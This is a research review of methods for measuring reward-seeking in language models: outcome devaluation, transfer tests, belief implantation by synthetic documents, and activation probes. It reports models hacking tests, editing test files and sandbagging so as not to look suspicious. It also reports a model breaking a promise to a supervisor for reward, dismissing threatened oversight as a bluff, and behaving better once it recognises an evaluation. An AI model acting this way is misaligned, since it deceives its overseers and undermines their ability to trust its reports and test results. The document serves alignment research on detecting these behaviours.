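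Even a large fall in the exploit rate after a model is told that the tests don't count can occur without reward-seeking. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal in three open-weight models that rises as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it rises over the turns before a hack. If a sense that the task is going badly triggers the exploit, then telling the model that the tests don't count might stop the exploit by making the failures matter less, even though expected reward played no part.

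An informal observation by nostalgebraist is perhaps the closest thing to a payoff test in language models. He distinguishes *reward-instilled reflexes*, which stay the same whatever the model learns about its situation, from *flexible reward-pursuit*, which adapts to new evidence. His example of a reflex is the mannered prose of Claude Fable 5, which he suspects comes from judge models that give high scores easily. A user can convince Fable that the mannerisms don't work on him, and Fable can accurately explain why, but it still has great difficulty stopping.

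But this removes only the user's approval. If Fable expects a judge to like the mannerisms regardless of what this user thinks, it still has a reason to use them. A proper test would need to change what Fable expects from the judge.

Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering earlier games, with the answer available in a file. Each model did this 20 times. The models often needed several games before they first used the file, but then almost always used it again, and Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". A model that weighed the choice afresh in each game would behave the same way, because opening the file helps in every later game too. Telling the models after their first hack that wins no longer counted would be an easy addition to this experiment, and could help separate a habit from a repeated choice.

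### Reward without the task, or the task without reward

TurnTrout's criterion for a reward optimizer can serve as a test. The system must choose reward over completing the task in more than 70% of its choices across diverse tasks. This preference must come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system must also be more than a lookup table and must try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

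He also predicts where such a preference would come from. A result would count against this prediction only if it also held in a model trained without texts about AI, survived the removal of stereotypes about misbehaving AIs, or came with a credible analysis tracing it to reinforcement learning alone. These conditions address the possibility that a model seeks reward because it has read that AIs do.

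When only one option is rewarded, a model that targets reward should choose it, provided the model notices the option and believes it will be rewarded. A model that aims to pass tests should choose whichever option makes tests pass, so to separate the two, the rewarded option must not involve passing any. A model that uses a local heuristic should show no general preference, and one that has misread the task might choose the reward because it thinks the user wants that. The choice doesn't show whether a model values reward for itself or as a means to something else.

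Whether a model passes the 70% threshold also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. If a model took the reward in 95% of coding choices and 10% of other choices, its average would pass 70% only if coding made up more than about 71% of the test. Reporting results separately for each kind of task would be more informative.

No experiment described here meets all of these conditions, but the 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested the tampering part. Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was clearly broken. TurnTrout cites this as evidence for his view, but the same result could occur if the idea of tampering rarely came up, or if Claude had learned to leave such code alone.

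Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a more recent model, Claude Mythos, gained unauthorized access to a task's correct labels and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of copying answers would have produced the perfect score. The worse solution makes sense only if the model represented the possibility that someone would check, though it may have been avoiding detection for reasons other than the score.

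The Hugging Face agents also tried to deceive a scorer. This is closer than hard-coding a test to what TurnTrout means by influencing the reward signal. But METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had accidentally impossible tasks. They could not choose to complete the task without reward, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have preferred that to getting reward without completing the task.

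### A hint that contradicts the user

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, pairs a user's request for an odd or even number with a conflicting hint about reward in the prompt's metadata. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint when doing so appears to be rewarded. A reward-targeting computation should lead the model to follow the hint, while a model trying to do what the user asked should not follow it. There are no tests to pass, so a test-passing goal in the narrow sense favors neither response. A local heuristic should lead the model to follow the hint only if something in the prompt resembles a cue from training.

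The late-training version of o3 gamed more often than both an earlier version and the released o3. Rewording the instructions changed the rates a lot, but the late-training version still gamed the most. Several controls make it less plausible that the model was following a simple heuristic. It did not follow the hint when the field was named something like "cost" or "loss", so the hint's conspicuousness alone does not explain the behavior. Over training, it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade". By the end it could decode a hint written in a deliberately obscure programming language and act on it, which a rule triggered by a few familiar words would not have done.

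The researchers also tried to discourage gaming by telling the model that a given percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The late version reacted somewhat to the percentage but still sometimes gamed when a check was almost certain. In another variant, they told the model that a human would review its reasoning if it violated the instructions. It often reasoned that this was a bluff, for example because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

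This is further evidence that the model did not sincerely misread the request. But it considered nearly every interpretation of these prompts at length, and the researchers warn that it did not simply accept what they told it. They measured something closer to which interpretation the model tends to settle on, and how that changes over training. If the model decided that the metadata showed what the designers really wanted, it would see itself as obeying them, even though its behavior would look like reward-seeking to an observer.

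Commenters on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* disagree about what kind of reward-seeking the experiment shows. One argues that a model with long-term plans would be unlikely to reveal its misalignment for such a small gain, so the result suggests that the model only wants reward on the current task. Another replies that models with long-term plans may think about reward just as often, and that a model could correctly expect such minor misbehavior to have no serious consequences. The second commenter concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

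### Exploits the model never practiced

Researchers can also train a model on some exploits and test it on others. Transfer should be widest if training reinforced a computation that targets reward, and narrowest if it reinforced a local heuristic.

In an early transfer study from 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four sets of multiple-choice tasks that rewarded behavior such as sycophancy, here meaning telling people what they already believe. In each of 15 rounds, they sampled five answers per prompt and finetuned the model on the one with the highest reward. On four other sets of tasks, the model on average hacked 2.6 times as often as before training. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point for sorting email to 19 points for choosing between pieces of code. After training, the model also wrote more about what its conversation partner believed and how its answers would be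 evaluated.

One would expect that change in reasoning if training had strengthened thoughts about the grader. But the prompts for the code task specified that the model's choice would be evaluated with the tests provided, so the model could have chosen in good faith the code that passed them.

EleutherAI used exploits of real graders, finetuning models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and testing them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A transfer test that asks for hacks measures skill at finding them and may show little about how often a model hacks unprompted.

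*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking learned in its own training environment carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and at lower rates to harder LeetCode problems. The rates may be lower only because hacks are harder to carry out on difficult problems. A model's general ability can distort comparisons between models in the same way, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models to test whether reinforcement learning itself increases hacking.

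Coding exploits like these all get code past a checker, so transfer between code and flattery is a better test of whether the model has a test-passing goal. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game code raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Flattery does not make tests pass, so a test-passing goal does not explain the increase in sycophancy.

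Emergent misalignment could also explain these results without any reward-seeking. A useful control would offer the model a bad action that plainly earns no reward. A generally misaligned model might take it, but a model that misbehaves only for reward would have no reason to.

### Habits broad enough to look like reward-seeking

Each of these tests becomes less decisive as the habit becomes broader. Reinforcement learning covers many environments, so a model could learn a separate rule for each familiar sign of grading, such as following a field labelled "score", copying values from a test file, or claiming to meet each item on a rubric. A model could have these rules without representing a grader at all, yet they would transfer to many new tasks and would often favor the grader over the user. The model would even seem to redirect its effort if a test file stopped mattering and a rubric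 appeared.

A model that has only learned a collection of rules should fail when none of them fits. To test this, researchers would need a grader unlike those in training, whose preferences the model has to infer, or an exploit that fails in a way that requires a new approach. nostalgebraist imagines a model that learned one command for escaping a flawed training environment and now runs it at the start of every session, even on computers where it cannot work. A habit like that isn't enough to decode an obscure hint, or to try one exploit after another and adjust each time. But adaptability alone doesn't show that a model is seeking reward, because a model determined to pass tests would adapt too.

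Models may also pursue reward flexibly in some situations and hardly at all in others. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never cheats in his daily programming work, though it cheated so much in METR's evaluation that METR could not assign it a meaningful score. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that models behave differently when a task looks as if a grader will score it. In the discussion, the metagaming study's author replied that models hack fairly regularly in everyday coding, and nostalgebraist accepted that people's experiences differ with how they use the models. A reasonable test of his suggestion would be to give a model the same task once as a conversation and once as a formal problem with a scoring rule.

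### When the model recognizes the test

A reward-seeking model has a reason to hide its reward-seeking when it recognizes a test for it. Højmark and colleagues ran versions of their experiment in which they used the prompt to tell the model that the grader preferred one coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and submitted code in the users' style. An observer who counted only coding styles would have recorded both models as loyal to users.

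Clear cases of this were rare in the two versions of o3 trained with reinforcement learning. They were noticeably more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the conflict appeared in the user's message. Højmark and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may trust claims in a user's message less than the same claims from a developer, and so recognize the test more easily.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its reward-seeking can appear to decline while actually increasing. Suppose an early version would follow the grader in 50% of cases if it never recognized the test. If it recognizes the test in 10% of those cases and sides with the user instead, it follows the grader in 45% of all cases. If a later version would follow the grader in 70% of cases but recognizes the test in half of them, the observed rate falls to 35%. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the prompt, the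 later version of o3 followed the grader less than the earlier one did. Yet on their reward-seeking evaluations, the later version searched for grading files more often. They attribute the difference between these results at least partly to the growth of metagaming, but they can rarely show that a particular choice resulted from recognizing a test.

Safety training also makes these tests harder to interpret. The released o3 followed the hint in the toy environment less often than the late-training version, which might mean that safety training reduced its interest in reward. But one participant in the discussion reports that when the released model ignores the hint, it reasons at length that it is probably in an alignment evaluation. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which reducing models' awareness of being evaluated increased covert misbehavior,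 and adding such awareness decreased it. A low rate of exploits in a recognizable test may therefore underestimate the rate elsewhere.

A more realistic prompt helps only until the model notices the conflict the researchers planted. Højmark and colleagues therefore removed the grader's preferences from the prompt and taught them to the model beforehand by finetuning it on invented documents.

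## Measuring reward-seeking by changing beliefs about the grader

A model that writes code to get a high reward from its grader should write different code once it believes that the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues use this prediction to measure reward-seeking. They train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about what graders reward, give both the same tasks, and compare the results.

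Most of their experiments look at programming style, where there is no right answer. For example, Python has two common ways to build a list:

```python
names = [user.name for user in users]   # list comprehension

names = []                              # for-loop
for user in users:
    names.append(user.name)
```

Both versions produce the same list and pass the same tests, so a model has no reason to switch between them if it is only copying test values out of habit or trying to pass tests. A model that switches when its beliefs about the grader change must be using those beliefs in some way. The other two style choices were single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops on them.

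### Problems with stating the belief in the prompt

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier than training a model to believe it, and it works in simple cases. When Højmark and colleagues instructed a model to please one party above all others, its coding style reliably followed that party's stated preference.

Models often ignored the stated preferences unless the prompt also told them to think about each party's wishes. Without that instruction, the results depended on details that should not matter. The o3 checkpoints (versions saved during reinforcement learning, before safety training) reacted most when the preferences were in the user's message, but GPT-5.5 reacted most when they were in the developer's. When one line of made-up metadata naming the task "subtle_bug" was added, GPT-5.5's preference for the grader fell from +19 and +40 percentage points to −9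 and −5.

Højmark and colleagues also criticize the prompt method for failing to rank the later o3 checkpoint as more reward-seeking than the earlier one. That argument is partly circular, because it assumes the ranking that the method is supposed to establish. The later checkpoint was also worse at following unrelated instructions, which would weaken its response to any preference stated in a prompt. A better reason to distrust the method is that its results are sensitive to wording and placement. Many of the claims in the prompts are also implausible. For example, a model would probably not believe a prompt that said OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops.

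### Teaching the belief through documents

Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning, which leaves no planted conflict in the prompt for the model to notice. They first describe a fictional world in which, for example, graders reward list comprehensions. A language model extracts facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, totaling about 10 million tokens. They then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. One document is the script of a programming video, in which 96% of solutions that consistently use comprehensions pass code quality checks.

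The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models respond. If they described models writing comprehensions, the trained model might just imitate those models, and its change of style would not be evidence of its attitude to graders.

A model can also learn a fact without using it. In early experiments, models answered direct questions about the documents correctly but often ignored the information when they wrote code. The standard method puts a tag at the start of each document and mixes in ordinary web text, which keeps models from bringing up the new facts everywhere. Højmark and colleagues removed both so that models would recall the facts more often. Even then, models rarely mentioned the facts in some coding environments.

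### Belief transfer and the opposing party

At first, the documents described only one party's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested these documents on models they had trained to please a particular party, and the models' style changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from its documents about an invented EU regulation that favored list comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions to please them.

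Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *belief transfer* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It could make a helpful model look like a reward-seeker, because the model might assume that graders reward whatever users want. The paper adds that the training might also just bring ideas to mind more readily.

*Contrastive synthetic document finetuning* deals with both problems by giving the grader and a second party opposite preferences. For example, one copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. The second party can be OpenAI's leadership, the users of AI coding tools, or EU law, which serves as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

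A simple equation shows why this helps. Let R be the rate at which a model writes comprehensions, and suppose that

$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R} = b + g\,x_G + d\,x_D$$

The left side is the log-odds, or logit, of R, and b is the model's ordinary leaning. The variable x_G is +1 if the model believes the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes the grader prefers loops, and x_D is defined the same way for the developer. The weights g and d measure how much each party's preference influences the model.

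If the documents describe only the grader, and the model assumes that the developer agrees, x_G and x_D change together from −1 to +1, and the logit rises by 2(g + d). This rise is 2 for both a pure reward-seeker (g = 1, d = 0) and a model that follows only its developer (g = 0, d = 1). If the documents instead describe the grader and developer as disagreeing, the difference in logit between the copies is 2(g − d), which is +2 for the reward-seeker and −2 for the model that follows its developer.

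Højmark and colleagues define the gap for a feature f, such as using comprehensions, as

$$\Delta_f = \text{logit}\,R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{logit}\,R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first R is the rate of f in the copy that believes the grader prefers f and the other party prefers the alternative. The second R is the rate of f in the copy with the reverse beliefs. A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's.

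Log-odds keep the measure sensitive when a model almost always or almost never uses a feature. A rise from 50% to 59% changes the log-odds by 0.36, while a rise from 90% to 99% changes them by 2.40. The researchers add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count to avoid infinite values at 0% and 100%.

Because the gap is a difference, a value of zero could mean that both parties influence the model equally or that neither influences it.

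### Breaking a promise for the grader

The same method can test choices that matter more than coding style. In one task, a model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, and to get them it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of each o3 checkpoint that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught a second copy the reverse.

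| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when graders reward completion | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column comes from the rounded rates, without the imaginary counts. For the late checkpoint, the calculation is

$$\ln\frac{0.87}{0.13} - \ln\frac{0.09}{0.91} = 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21$$

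Changing the belief therefore multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 for the late checkpoint and about 2 for the early one. In a second experiment, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, changing the belief again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

A goal of passing tests does not explain the fall to 9%, because the task was the same under both beliefs. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so learning that graders reward completion changed little, perhaps because it already assumed this. The early checkpoint fell well below its starting rate under both beliefs, probably because the documents made honesty more prominent, as Højmark and colleagues suggest.

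In one transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considers admitting that it cannot finish the task, reasons that the grader's unit tests would then fail, and decides to make the promise and break it. This looks much more like a reward-targeting computation than a habit or a misunderstanding, but one selected transcript doesn't show how common such reasoning is. The test situation also resembled situations in the documents, so the test doesn't show that the belief would have the same effect in unfamiliar ones.

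### Models with known loyalties

To check whether the method would point to the grader regardless of what a model was trained to do, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three model organisms. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please graders, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. To make the training data, they told the model to act for one party in situations where the parties wanted different things, and kept the attempts in which it did. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing that party seemed to be its own goal.

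On short Python problems, each of the three models favored the party it had learned to please. When the documents gave the grader and users conflicting preferences, the grader-pleasing model's two copies differed by 81 points in how often they used comprehensions. The grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models also gave the expected results on three other sets of coding tasks. The user-pleasing model did not, and on average it slightly favored the grader on all three.

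The researchers attribute this to the model, not their method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader, and earlier user-pleasing versions often reasoned that OpenAI's policies outranked the user. The user-pleasing version had also learned its loyalty least thoroughly. When asked directly, it said it served users on 82% of questions, while the grader and leadership versions named their own party on 99% and 94%. It still favored users more than the original model did on all four sets of tasks.

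These explanations are plausible, but someone who did not know how the model was trained would have concluded that it slightly preferred graders to users on most of the tasks. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing a model before and after training than for determining whether a model favors graders or users.

### Four checkpoints from one training run

Højmark and colleagues next measured four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions of each conflict. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these involved moral conflicts, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. They scored only the style of the code, not the moral choices.

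The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over all 14 sets, trended upward during training, whichever party the documents set against the grader. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
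| Promise-breaking | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises with tools | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results are mixed for the ethical dilemmas and the programming exercises. On the dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The researchers do not know why, but suggest that the model may seek reward less on these tasks or recall the documents less often.

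The probabilities account for the limited number of outputs but not for differences between training runs, since each rate comes from a single finetuned copy. In one check on a smaller model, five copies trained on resampled documents wrote comprehensions at rates between 82% and 86%. However, any two copies shared more than four-fifths of their documents, so the rates could vary more with new documents.

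A rising gap between the grader and users could mean that the grader gained influence or that users lost it. The pairs without the grader make the first explanation more likely. If only users had lost influence, the gap between users and EU law would have fallen, but it probably rose slightly. Users, leadership and EU law could all have lost influence, but EU law probably had little to lose, and the small gaps between the three suggest that users and leadership had little more.

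Another possible explanation is that the late checkpoint remembered the documents better. Among the fifth of samples with the longest reasoning on the ten sets with moral conflicts, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1% at the first checkpoint to 11% at the last. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the samples that recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still rose on every pairing with the grader, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's samples on any of those ten sets, so the comparison is much less secure than the probability implies.

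A harder problem is that the checkpoints' reasoning hardly ever mentioned anyone's preference except the grader's, even though they could report the other preferences well when asked. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions the graders' preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's preference for double ones. If the model did not represent the leadership's preference, it was not choosing between the two. It might have used the grader's preference as its only information about good style, which the opposing preferences were meant to prevent.

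Højmark and colleagues think that models best recall the preferences of the party they want to please. Their leadership-pleasing model correctly reported EU law's preference only 27% of the time after learning that the leadership wanted the opposite, but almost always did so after learning about EU law alone. The same could be true of o3 and graders, but what a model remembers is weaker evidence than a choice it makes with both preferences in mind.

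### Models trained on exploits

The reward-hacker experiment bears most directly on what training reinforces. Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, with reinforcement learning on coding tasks graded by unit tests. The training rewarded any accepted solution, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then taught the original and trained versions of each model the same beliefs about coding style and gave them short Python problems.

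| Difference in the rate of comprehensions | gpt-oss-120b, original | gpt-oss-120b, reward hacker | Kimi K2.5, original | Kimi K2.5, reward hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead for the grader over the other three parties | 33 points | 86 points | 2 points | 15 points |
| Lead for the grader over users | 29 points | 83 points | 0 points | 7 points |

Quotation marks and error handling followed the same pattern. On the other three sets of tasks, the reward hackers generally favored the grader more than the original models did. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise-breaking task, where the results were very uncertain because the model almost never wrote code that catches errors.

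Højmark and colleagues infer that the reward hackers learned a broad tendency to satisfy graders, rather than only narrow hacking heuristics, because the documents never mention the exploits the models had practiced. For gpt-oss-120b, this is a strong argument against the simplest alternative. A rule such as "if a test fails, edit the test file" would not make a model's use of comprehensions depend on whether graders prefer them. Neither would a goal of passing tests, because code in either style passes. Redwood Research had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which is consistent with the measured difference.

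### How much the exploit training explains

The result is weaker evidence about how the tendency arose. The original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader by 33 points, so the training strengthened an existing preference. We would expect this from the single-update example if processing about graders was active while the model edited tests. Kimi K2.5 started with almost no such preference, and after learning to hack, it still favored the grader less than half as much as the original gpt-oss-120b did. Perhaps a model needs some initial preference for graders before exploits can strengthen it much, but two models are too few to tell.

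The measurement also came after the training had finished. The first edits to test files might have come from a local heuristic, with sensitivity to graders developing later. A concept of the grader could have gained influence without helping to cause those first edits, like the unused concept in the single-update example. Researchers could measure checkpoints throughout the exploit training to find out whether sensitivity to graders rises before or after the model begins to hack regularly.

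The comparison also lacked a version trained for equally long on tests that the model could not edit. This control matters because o3's preference for the grader also grew during ordinary reinforcement learning, where Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful hacks were very rare. Some of the 53-point rise in gpt-oss-120b might therefore come from training against tests in general, whether or not the model exploited them.

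A model's sensitivity to the grader in one choice also does not show that this sensitivity causes the exploit. A network can be broadly sensitive to what graders reward and have a separate habit of editing test files. Højmark and colleagues used problems with one impossible test to check whether the reward hackers still hacked after learning from the documents. The gpt-oss-120b hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts, the same as the original model. But it wrote special cases into its solution that made the impossible test pass in 39% of attempts, compared with 16% for the original. So the form of the exploit changed while the tendency to get past the test remained. A habit of editing files probably would not produce this result, but a goal of passing tests could explain it just as well as a goal of getting reward could.

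The same model also sought information in a way that looks more like a reflex. In one check, when asked simple chat questions about which style a party preferred, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 cases. These cases typically involved trying to search a repository, the web or some other source that was not available. The researchers see this as information-seeking behavior learned in training, appearing where there was nothing to find, but a general habit of using tools could look the same.

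Kimi K2.5's training may instead have mostly strengthened a local heuristic. After learning from the documents, its reward-hacking version still edited the test file in 13% of attempts, compared with none for the original model. It thus kept more of the specific exploit, and it was much less sensitive to graders. But the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which may have little effect on a model from another company, so the method may have underestimated its sensitivity to graders.

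A more direct experiment would teach the reward hackers that graders reject any submission with altered tests, while another party doesn't mind altered tests. If the models believed this and still edited test files, the edits would probably not depend on expected reward. This would be outcome devaluation with an implanted belief, and it would test the exploit itself instead of an unrelated choice of style.

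### Limits of implanted beliefs

When the method finds no gap, the result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the measurements became reliable, so a small gap on a new model could mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the documents are unsuitable. The concepts in the documents may not match the model's own concepts of its grader or developer. Training on the documents could also change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers did not compare the original and finetuned models across a wide range of unrelated prompts.

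The tasks were mostly short and simple, and the o3 trend comes from one training run. A party or document that the researchers left out, such as OpenAI's published specification for model behavior, might influence the models more than the grader does.

A model that becomes a better programmer might also come to associate code more closely with graders than with company leadership, without caring more about reward. Højmark and colleagues suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they have not yet done so. One reader of the paper similarly commented that a leadership policy on quotation marks is an odd thing for a model to believe in. When the researchers asked an early and a late o3 checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents seemed, the late one gave slightly lower ratings to the documents about every party,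 which is weak evidence against a growing bias toward the grader.

On one view, a model that has learned to behave well misbehaves only when it has a justification, and reasoning about graders provides one ("the grader wants this"). This could explain part of the promise-breaking result, since the belief that graders reward completion would justify breaking the promise. It explains the style results less convincingly, because writing a list comprehension doesn't require a justification.

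The method would stop working if models recognized that their new beliefs were false. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 outputs for signs of this and found one case, in which a reward hacker raised the possibility that the information about graders was a "red herring". The search could detect only doubts stated in the outputs, and more capable models might recognize the false beliefs more often.

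A behavioral gap also doesn't show which internal representation produces it. One reader suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened concepts of graders that the model already had from pretraining. If so, suppressing those concepts in the model's activations should shrink the gap between the two copies. Højmark and colleagues did not try this.

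## Tracing exploits to internal concepts in models trained to exploit

When a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about a grader, something inside the model must represent those beliefs. Researchers can look for this representation in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token and layer. They have mostly looked in models deliberately trained to exploit a grader, because they know roughly what to look for in those models.

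### What counts as using a concept of the grader

An exploit routes through a concept of the grader if that concept is one of the steps that produce the exploit. To show this, an experimenter needs evidence that the concept can be read from the activations, that it is active before the model commits to the exploit, and that removing it makes the exploit less likely.

Identifying the concept behind an exploit is harder than finding a signal that separates exploits from honest code, because such a signal might respond to test-related words or bad code rather than to anything about a grader.

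Timing matters because a finished lookup table is visibly an exploit, so a model that has just written one may represent it as an exploit without having planned to write one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, when Claude Opus 4.6 misreported the result of a calculation tool. They found signs of deception only at the misreported number, not before it, and concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

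The experimenter has to remove a concept to test whether it contributes to the exploit, because a concept can be active early and contribute nothing, like the unused concept of the test in the single-update example. The experimenter also has to remove something irrelevant for comparison, since any damage to a network might make it worse at exploiting. Even when a concept does contribute, removing it can have little effect if another computation also supports the exploit. Suppose a heuristic and a reward-targeting computation each add 6 to an exploit's logit, from a baseline of −4. The exploit's probability is 0.9997 with both, 0.88 with either one removed, and 0.02 with neither. Removing one lowers the probability by only 12 percentage points because the other is nearly sufficient by itself.

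### Tools for reading and changing activations

The simplest tool is a *concept direction*. Researchers collect activations on texts that express a concept, h⁺, and on matched texts that do not, h⁻, and average the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

The product h·d then measures how strongly a new activation expresses the concept. Adding a threshold turns this measure into a basic *probe*.

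A direction meant to represent one concept can also represent others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) built one direction from passages where Qwen3.5-27B decided to hack an impossible coding task and another from passages where it declined. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where unrelated directions would be near 0. Both kinds of passage tend to come just before the model acts, so the shared part may represent finishing the task. Meek and colleagues subtracted one direction from the other to cancel the shared part. The words closest to the hacking end of the result included "trick" and "disguised", which could describe fooling a grader but also apply where there is no grader.

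A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of features without anyone choosing a concept in advance, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Someone then has to work out what a feature means from the texts on which it is active. *Circuit Tracing* uses a related component, a cross-layer transcoder, to replace parts of a network with a more interpretable version. It then traces steps from the prompt to the output in a diagram called an *attribution graph*.

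A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation h into a description z, and another, the reconstructor, turns z back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to minimize the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

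AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. Once trained, they recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Their descriptions often contain invented details, such as a quotation that isn't in the prompt, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on broad themes and on claims that recur at several tokens.

These tools only read. *Steering* changes activations while the model runs. With d̂ as a direction of length 1, the common operations are

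$$\text{add: } h + s\,\hat d \qquad \text{remove: } h - (h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d \qquad \text{cap: } h - \max(0,\, h\cdot\hat d - \tau)\,\hat d$$

Adding shifts every activation by the same amount s, while capping changes only activations that exceed the threshold τ. Meek and colleagues used capping partly because the hacking signal seemed to spike shortly before a hack. They report that their interventions substantially reduced hacking with little harm to the model's other abilities.

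| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept direction or probe | Whether a chosen concept is readable, and at which tokens | Whether the model uses it, and whether the label fits |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned features are active | What they mean, and whether the dictionary lacks the relevant concept |
| Attribution graph | A plausible path from features to the output | Whether the original network follows that path |
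| Natural language autoencoder | Hypotheses nobody thought to test | Whether a given statement is true, and what in the activation prompted it |
| Steering or removal | Whether changing a direction changes the output | What the direction represents, and whether another could replace it |

### A model taught to please a flawed reward model

The best-studied example is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of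 these biases and to hide why it did so.

The model also began to act on the biases it had only read about, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. It came to add such a verse about 85% of the time. Training had never rewarded these verses directly, so 47 separate habits would not explain the behavior.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's tendency to favor reward models' preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points over training. To measure this, researchers gave the model news articles, one of which attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The result makes it less plausible that reading about a behavior made the model more likely to adopt it regardless of any reward model.

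Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). One method was to examine which sparse-autoencoder features were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents, which made the relevant concept easier to find.

Anthropic researchers later identified a feature that represents reward-model biases as the fictitious paper describes them. It was active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried, whatever the topic. Without the chat formatting, it was active on only one of the same texts. The concept seemed to have become part of how the model represented itself as an assistant.

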